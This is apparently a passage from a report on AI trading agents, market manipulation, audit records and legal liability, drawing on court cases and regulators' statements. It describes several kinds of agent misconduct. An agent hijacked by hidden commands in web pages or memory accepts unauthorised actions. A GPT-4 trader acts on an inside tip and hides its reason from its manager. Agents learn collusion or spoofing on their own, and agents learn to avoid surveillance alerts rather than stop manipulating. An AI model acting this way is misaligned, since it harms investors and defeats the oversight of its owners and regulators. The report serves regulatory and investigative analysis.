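In the third case, the FBI launched a crypto token called NexFundAI and posed as a client seeking help with trading. CLS Global, a market maker based in the United Arab Emirates, used an algorithm to trade the token between wallets it controlled, which made the token look popular. An employee admitted to the undercover investigators that this was wash trading. Prosecutors announced charges in October 2024. The company pleaded guilty the following January and agreed to pay about $428,000.

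Blockchain records are public, so anyone could see the wallets trading with each other. The records do not show who owns the wallets, which is why the undercover conversations were useful. An investigator may not get that kind of evidence if software chooses the trades and no employee discusses them.

### What changes when agents trade

Agents can make it harder to tell which accounts have the same owner. Thousands of unrelated customers may run their agents through the same AI company's servers, so a shared internet address no longer suggests a shared owner. A dishonest owner can also spread fifty agents across different servers and accounts in other people's names. The Consolidated Audit Trail's customer identifier links accounts only if the owner trades under the same identity in each.

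Similar trades are also weaker evidence of a plan, since agents can end up acting together in the five ways described earlier. Each would leave different evidence:

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| One owner told them to sell | The same instruction in each agent's records, shared funding, or profits that reach one person |
| They read the same false report | The report in each agent's input log, and someone who bet on a fall before it appeared |
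| They share a model's error | The same model sold for unrelated owners, with no common beneficiary |
| An attacker hijacked them | Hidden commands in a web page or stored memory, and actions outside the owners' instructions |
| They learned to collude | No message or common instruction, but a consistent response when one agent stops cooperating |

A comparison group would help distinguish the first explanation from the third. Suppose 1,000 other accounts used the same model and received the same news. If 900 of them also sold, the twenty accounts probably behaved normally for that model. If only ten did, the investigator should look much harder for a connection between the twenty. Brokers cannot make this comparison unless they know which model each account uses.

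Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. Almost all studies that record messages between agents cover one firm's system or a simulation.

Finding the source of a mistake is difficult even within one team of agents. In a test that the survey cites, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%. The test did not involve trading agents, but it suggests that an investigator with a complete transcript may still be unsure how a decision began.

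### What an agent's records should hold

A useful audit trail would connect each order to everything that led to it. The survey by Ren and colleagues ranks ten kinds of record by how many of the reviewed studies keep them. The table compares that ranking with what an investigator of coordinated trading would need.

| Record | What it helps to establish | How common it is in the survey |
|---|---|---|
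| Agent's identity and owner | Who is responsible, and what other agents they run | Not one of the ten kinds |
| Inputs, with their time and source | Whether many agents read the same report | Second most common |
| Model version and settings | Whether the accounts share a model | Third |
| Changes to memory | Whether an old false report influenced a new order | Sixth |
| Permissions and the intent behind an order | Whether the owner had authorised the trade | Only a handful of studies |
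| Human approvals and interventions | Who allowed, changed or stopped the order | Only a handful |
| Broker or exchange records of orders and trades | What the agent actually bought and sold | Only a handful |
| Tool calls | Which data, accounts and services the agent used | Not listed separately |

The studies most often record the agent's own reasoning. The survey lists five records as necessary to reconstruct a decision: inputs, reasoning, the link between order and intent, the model version and human interventions. No study keeps more than three of them. This ranking is provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. The survey also covers research systems, and banks may keep better records.

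An agent's explanation of a trade can be false. In one experiment the survey describes, GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure and received an inside tip. It traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. A model's written reasoning is not reliable proof of whether it colluded, so investigators should treat it as a lead and check it against records the agent cannot edit.

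Investigators can also rerun the model, though this check is imperfect too. In tests with identical inputs, leading models repeated their decisions 50–96% of the time, according to Ren and colleagues. If an agent bought a share and its model buys again in six of ten reruns, this would show that the original purchase was plausible, but not that a particular headline caused it. The investigator could repeat the test without the headline and compare the results, if the firm had kept the other inputs and the exact model version.

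A stricter design, called Authority-Inference Separation, produces better records as it trades. The language model can only propose a trade. Ordinary software then checks the agent's identity, permissions and approvals before issuing a single-use code for that exact order. In the developers' tests, an agent without this separation accepted all 36 unauthorised actions, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The separated design accepted none and passed all eight legitimate cases. Its records show who authorised a trade, but not why the model proposed it.

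Existing rules cover only part of this audit trail. European order records identify the algorithm responsible for a firm's investment decision or for executing the order, but a retail customer's agent may appear only as the customer. The AFM's proposal for a registered sponsor behind every agent would help to close this gap, but a registration number would not reveal an owner who used other people's names.

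Storage rules are also unclear. US brokers must keep electronic records in a form that cannot be changed, or keep a history of changes from which the original can be restored. The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not list algorithmic trading as high-risk. Ren and colleagues conclude that neither rule settles whether firms must keep an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning. Even if the AI Act applied, six months would be too short for an investigation like the one into Sarao.

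Keeping everything would be expensive and would expose customers' private information. A reasonable compromise would be to keep short, tamper-proof records of every order for several years and the full inputs for a shorter period, and to extend storage whenever there is an alert or complaint.

### Attribution, deterrence and repair

Good records are most useful for establishing who was responsible. They can also protect innocent people. An owner whose agent sold because of a false headline could use them to show that the headline came from someone else and that the agent's instructions were ordinary.

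Records may deter owners who expect to be caught. If a scheme would earn $1 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the penalty must exceed $10 million before the scheme loses money on average. Long delays before punishment weaken deterrence because the manipulator can keep trading in the meantime. Better records could raise the chance of punishment, but only if someone has time to examine them.

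Records also help firms repair errors, which is a less obvious benefit. In Ren and colleagues' example of the false analyst upgrade, the firm starts a review after a loss. It finds from the records that the original news feed never carried the upgrade, so it deletes the false memory and identifies both purchases that relied on it. An unrelated bond trade can stand. The firm also finds that the agent's memory lists a purchase of 3,000 shares, while the broker's records list 2,800.

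Starting such a review only after a loss would miss many problems. The survey cites a study of attacks on trading teams in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero. An agent can therefore follow an attacker's instructions without its owner noticing anything wrong with the account.

Order records arrive too late to stop a fast scheme. Brokers generally have until the next morning to report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, whereas the agents in the simulated crash sold within minutes. A broker's live alerts are quicker, but an analyst who followed the six steps above would still be too late. A live alert can help only if it triggers an automatic response, such as a freeze, which again risks stopping honest traders.

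Self-learning agents might also adapt to surveillance. The AFM describes a deliberately extreme scenario in which agents learn which behaviour triggers alerts and which trades are easiest to justify. The regulator does not consider the whole scenario realistic, but this part is plausible. If a firm penalises an agent for every alert during training, the agent may learn to avoid alerts instead of manipulation. Firms could reduce this risk by testing agents against surveillance rules that were not used in training.

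## Intent and responsibility when agents coordinate without an agreement

Even a complete audit trail may not settle a case, because many of the relevant laws depend on what a person intended or agreed to. In the US futures market, spoofing is an offence only if someone meant to cancel the orders. Cartel law requires an agreement or something close to one. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades that create false signals or artificial prices, and its wording on them does not mention intent. These differences matter much more when agents learn a scheme that nobody asked for than when an owner orders one. No public case has yet tested how the laws apply to schemes that agents learn on their own.

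### What each law requires

| Law | Operative words | State of mind or agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on spoofing in futures | "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" | Intent to cancel when placing the order |
| US ban on manipulating share prices | "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security" | A purpose of drawing others in |
| US ban on disorderly futures trading at the close | "intentional or reckless disregard" | Intent or recklessness |
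| US cartel law (the Sherman Act) | "contract, combination … or conspiracy" | An agreement |
| EU cartel law | "agreements" and "concerted practices" | An agreement or knowing coordination |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, on orders and trades | "false or misleading signals" or "an abnormal or artificial level" | None stated |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, on spreading information | "knew, or ought to have known" | Knowledge or carelessness |

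US law does not always require intent for a trading violation. In *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the futures regulator, the CFTC, explained the bans on spoofing and on disorderly trading at the close. Recklessness is not enough for spoofing, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices*. But the statute that bans spoofing also bans trades that "violate" bids or offers, such as buying at a price above the lowest offer. Kluchenek's *Deterring Disruption* (2013) notes that this ban appears to apply whatever the trader's state of mind. A separate CFTC rule covers anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses a manipulative device.

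The European ban on manipulation (EUR-Lex, 2024) covers orders, trades and "any other behaviour" likely to give a false signal about supply, demand or price. Its examples include algorithmic orders that "initiate or exacerbate a trend". To defend itself, a trader must establish both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that a national authority has formally approved for that market. When a company breaks the ban, national law can also hold liable the individuals who took part in the decision.

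The difference between the EU and the United States is smaller in practice. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, argues that enforcing the EU definition still depends on showing intent, negligence or some other state of mind. EU law also requires criminal penalties only when manipulation is serious and intentional, although Azzutti notes that member states may use a lower standard.

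Cartel law does not cover coordination among fifty agents with one owner, because a business cannot conspire with itself. It could apply to agents of competing firms, but competitors are generally allowed to watch each other's prices and respond independently. The Q-learning traders in simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji learned to collude in a similar way, using only prices and their own profits.

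### How a program's design revealed its user's purpose

In 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs to trade for him. They used the spoofing pattern described earlier, placing small orders that he wanted filled and large orders on the other side of the market to move the price. One round in copper futures took about two-thirds of a second. Over ten weeks Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

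A jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction, and Judge Ripple (2017) explained why in *USA v. Michael Coscia*. Coscia's trading program placed a small order and large orders. It cancelled the large orders after a very short time, as soon as any part of one traded, or once the small order had traded in full, so the large orders had almost no chance of trading. The program's designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market.

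The trading records supported this reading of the design:

| Measurement | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could trade with them while they were open, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court answered that lawful traders cancel in response to events after they place an order, while Coscia had intended to cancel from the start. When investigators asked him in earlier testimony why only the large orders had cancellation rules, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The court accepted that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but held that a jury could find intent from all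 of it together.

### A programmer who did not share the purpose

Prosecutors did not charge Coscia's programmer, because they thought he did not know Coscia intended to do anything wrong. They did charge Jitesh Thakkar, whose company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for Navinder Sarao after the 2010 flash crash. The software kept Sarao's large orders last in the queue at each price and cancelled them as soon as any part traded. The US law firm Perkins Coie reported that Sarao paid the company $24,200 and made more than $1 million from spoofing with the software.

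Sarao testified for the prosecution but damaged its case. According to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), he was confident that Thakkar knew enough about trading to understand what the software was for. But he also said they had never agreed to spoof the market and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because prosecutors had not shown an agreement.

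On the remaining charges, the government had to prove that Thakkar knew, or had reason to know, how Sarao was using the software and that Thakkar substantially helped him. The jury deadlocked, with ten of the twelve jurors favouring acquittal. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the government then dropped the prosecution.

The civil case, by contrast, ended in a settlement. Edge accepted a court order stating that it had written the software knowing that its customer planned to spoof, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020). The company gave up its $24,200 fee, paid a penalty of twice that amount and accepted a two-year ban on programming for traders in the markets the CFTC regulates. Rosen (2020) reports that the CFTC agreed to drop its charges against Thakkar. Because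 Edge settled, no court decided at trial whether it knew of the customer's plan.

### When nobody wrote the strategy

If an AI agent learned to spoof on its own, its trading records could look just like Coscia's. But nobody would have asked for a decoy, and the code would contain no explicit rule for cancelling large orders.

An investigator could identify the rule the agent learned by testing it in simulation. If the agent cancelled its large order in 9,990 of 10,000 situations where the order was about to trade, this would show that the large orders worked as decoys, but not that the owner wanted decoys. The court could infer Coscia's purpose from his program because he had asked for that design. It could not draw the same inference about an owner whose agent found the strategy itself.

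Prosecutors could look for evidence of the owner's intent in how the owner trained, selected and supervised the agent. The reward function might include gains on a position outside the market, as in the benchmark experiment by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman. The owner might have compared several trained versions and chosen one whose profits came from cancelled orders. Or the owner might have seen a surveillance alert and let the agent keep trading. In that last case, the owner would have known about the pattern, which makes intent much easier to infer.

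A strict intent test creates a bad incentive, because an owner who never checks their agents is safer from liability than one who does. A recklessness standard reduces this problem by treating failure to check for an obvious risk as a fault in itself.

The developer of a general-purpose model would be harder to prosecute than Thakkar. Thakkar had a contract describing how Sarao wanted his orders to behave, whereas a model developer may know nothing about a customer's trading. A developer that trained a model on a customer's spoofing strategy, or kept supporting the model after learning how the customer used it, would be easier to charge. Conspiracy would be harder to prove against either kind of developer. Sarao and Thakkar had discussed the software's functions in detail, and the judge still found too little evidence of an agreement. Two owners who have never met, but whose agents learn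 to cooperate, are much further from having an agreement.

### An order, a learned scheme and a deception

Suppose fifty agents buy a token, push its price from $1.00 to $1.50 and then sell to investors who arrive late. The table covers the case where one person owns all the agents and the relevant market abuse laws apply to the token. Those laws do not always apply, however. The US spoofing ban, for example, covers only trading under the rules of a registered entity, such as a futures exchange.

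| What happened | Laws that depend on intent | EU wording on orders and trades |
|---|---|---|
| The owner told the agents to do it | The owner is probably liable | The owner is probably liable |
| The agents learned to do it | The owner is probably not liable without knowledge or, under some laws, recklessness | The owner may be liable |
| A third party deceived the agents with false news | The third party is liable, not the owner | The third party is liable; the owner's position is less clear |

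The owner who gives the instruction is the easiest to judge, because the instruction is direct evidence of purpose. If the owner also praises the token online without disclosing that they hold it, there is another ground for the case under the European text, which lists undisclosed conflicts of this kind as manipulation.

If the agents learned the scheme, the EU wording fits surprisingly well. The planning algorithms in Dou's second study bought first and then sold to trend-followers, which closely matches placing orders that "initiate or exacerbate a trend". The owner would need to show legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice, and showing that the agent found the strategy profitable would do little to establish either. A prosecutor who had to prove the owner's intent would have a much weaker case.

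The EU text is harder to apply if each of the fifty agents has a different owner. Each agent may have contributed only about a cent of the 50-cent rise, so an authority would struggle to say which one produced the artificial price. The regulation also covers "persons acting in collaboration" who gain control of supply or demand, but that phrase hardly fits people who have never communicated. Cartel law has the same gap because the owners made no agreement.

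When false news deceives the agents, the person who spread it is the obvious defendant. The EU rule on spreading false information applies if that person knew, or ought to have known, that the news was false. In the United States, Mark Jakob pleaded guilty to fraud after planting a false press release about Emulex in 2000.

The better view is that an investor whose agent sold on such a false release did not manipulate the market, because the investor really wanted to sell and sent no false signal, and whoever wrote the release caused the artificial price. A very literal reading of the EU text might still cover the sale, since it helped push the price to an artificial level. Even if the sale was not manipulation, an investment firm that owned the agent could have broken its separate duties to test and control its algorithms.

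### Whether the firm's responsibility is enough

One view is that existing rules suffice because firms answer for the tools they use. The AFM states that market participants remain fully accountable for their systems, however complex the technology. The firm chooses to deploy the agent, keeps the profit and can switch it off. A rule that applies to every tool also avoids arguments about whether a program counts as an agent, and firms cannot escape it by renaming their software.

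These are good reasons to hold firms to their compliance duties, but a firm can breach those duties without the intent that some offences require. If an agent learned to spoof, a regulator could fine the firm for poor controls even though no person had committed spoofing. An agent's retail owner might not face even that fine, because RTS 6 applies only to investment firms.

Goldstein argues that the legal approach may need to change. Regulators have looked for explicit communication or intent, he writes, because people find it hard to sustain collusion without them. Algorithms can sustain it by learning from prices and profits, so a test that works for people will miss collusion between algorithms. He thinks the case for change is even stronger for manipulation, because it can destabilise a market, while collusion mainly makes trading more expensive and prices less informative.

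Goldstein's argument applies better to cartel law and the US spoofing ban than to the Market Abuse Regulation, whose provisions on trades already require neither communication nor intent. He does not say what should replace the current test, and his own results show why finding a replacement is difficult. In price-trigger collusion, the algorithms punish a rival, which is a recognisable act that a law could prohibit. In over-pruning, however, the algorithms earn more only because each has mistakenly stopped placing large orders, and a law could hardly require a firm to trade more aggressively.

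### Azzutti's proposals

Azzutti offers a more detailed replacement for EU law. He would treat an agent's conduct as the firm's own, much as the law can already attribute an employee's acts to a company. He rejects punishing the AI system itself. The system is not a legal person and owns nothing, so it cannot pay a fine, and a firm ordered to switch it off could change a few components and restart it.

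Azzutti's first proposed reform is to define manipulation by the harm it does. One version, from the legal scholar Matthijs Nelemans, would cover trades that put pressure on a price without adequate information to support them. Firms could then program measurable limits into their agents. Azzutti acknowledges that regulators would first have to define adequate information and measure each trader's contribution to the harm.

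He would also introduce two levels of liability:

- For criminal cases, the standard would be recklessness. Once an authority had identified suspicious trading, the firm would have to show that it had taken proper precautions and had legitimate business reasons for the trades. If it could not explain what its agent did, that would be enough to show a reckless lack of control.
- For administrative penalties, liability would be strict, meaning that the authority would not have to prove fault. Because some manipulation would be unintentional, there might be a cap on fines and compensation. Insurance or an industry fund could help to pay the victims.

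Strict liability would give firms a reason to prevent schemes they do not intend. Suppose better testing costs $200,000 a year and cuts the annual chance that a firm's agents learn a manipulative scheme from 10% to 1%. If each scheme would cost the firm $5 million in penalties, testing would save it an average of $450,000 a year, more than the testing costs. Under a rule that required intent, the firm would owe no penalties for these schemes, so testing would save it nothing.

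This incentive depends on the size of the penalty. Azzutti suggests that a regulator could penalize a firm by taking back its profits from the scheme. Because regulators will not discover every scheme, the penalty would have to exceed those profits, for example by including compensation for victims.

Shifting the burden of proof is the most contentious part of the plan. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove guilt. Language models do not always repeat a decision when given identical inputs, so an honest firm might be unable to explain a suspicious trade. Applied strictly, the rule might come close to banning opaque models from trading. The argument for shifting the burden is that the firm chose the model and holds nearly all the evidence about how it works. The shift seems easier to defend for administrative penalties than for criminal ones.

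Azzutti also wants to change who supervises trading. National authorities in the EU depend heavily on trading venues to report suspicious orders, and they receive no continuous feed of order-book data in a common format. He proposes surveillance across markets and borders, possibly led by ESMA. He would also hold trading venues liable if they neglected their duties to control algorithmic trading. More reporting would cost firms money, but without it an authority could miss a scheme that loses money in one country and makes a larger profit in another.

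### The risk to innocent traders

Judging trades by their effects could punish people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a company truthfully announces that its profits will fall, and 400 unconnected agents sell within four minutes. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, this kind of selling temporarily pushed the price about 10% below its new value. But each agent's owner had a good reason to sell, and a single order had little effect. If the law punished such sales, traders would react more slowly to accurate news, and prices would be wrong for longer.

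An annex to the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), lists warning signs for authorities to consider, but states that these do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves. A rapid price change after several accounts trade together could therefore justify an investigation without proving an offence.

Nelemans's definition would also protect the sellers in this example, because accurate information supported their trades. The definition is less clear about agents that sold because of a convincing lie. An investor who trades only on price trends might also struggle to show that adequate information supported the trades, although following trends is legal.

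A narrower test would be whether an order made sense apart from its effect on other traders. An agent that sells on bad news has a reason to sell even if nobody else reacts, whereas a spoofer's large buy orders are useful only because others react to them. But this test would also catch some ordinary trend-followers, who pay $103 for an asset worth $102 because they expect others to push the price higher. An effects-based rule therefore probably still needs to require deception or a failure to take reasonable care, to separate manipulation from a crowd of honest traders.

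### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators' statements in 2025 and 2026 have mostly explained existing duties or raised questions. Few create new obligations.

| Text | Status | Position on agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK market abuse law and RTS 6 | Binding | Covers algorithmic trading without separate liability rules for AI agents |
| US spoofing ban (enforced by the CFTC) and Market Access Rule (SEC) | Binding | Both predate today's agents and apply whatever software placed the order |
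| ESMA's February 2026 briefing | Non-binding guidance for supervisors | Firms are responsible even for algorithms they obtain from others |
| AFM's April 2026 study | Proposals for debate | Every trading agent should have a person or company on record as its sponsor |
| FCA's Mills Review | Recommendations | No need to rush to write new rules |
| FINRA's reports of December 2025 and 2026 | Suggested practices for US brokers | Existing rules apply whatever technology a broker uses |
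| Financial Stability Board, June 2026 | Consultation | Sound practices for adopting AI responsibly |

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, cannot make binding law, so its final recommendations will depend on national authorities to carry them out. A week after it opened its consultation, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks of AI further, but that request also created no duties for firms.

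Breeden has questioned the current approach more than the FCA has. In her June 2026 speech, she said that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient, because "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be necessary, but did not propose a new offence or a different test of intent. Liability for payment agents' mistakes is also unresolved, although the UK Treasury's planned consultation could address part of it.

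The AFM's study suggests that liability should stay with those who design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from an agent. This would make it hard for everyone involved to deny responsibility, but the study does not explain how to divide a loss among them. If a supplier's update caused a retail customer's agent to start manipulating prices, the supplier, the customer and perhaps the broker could all be liable under this approach.
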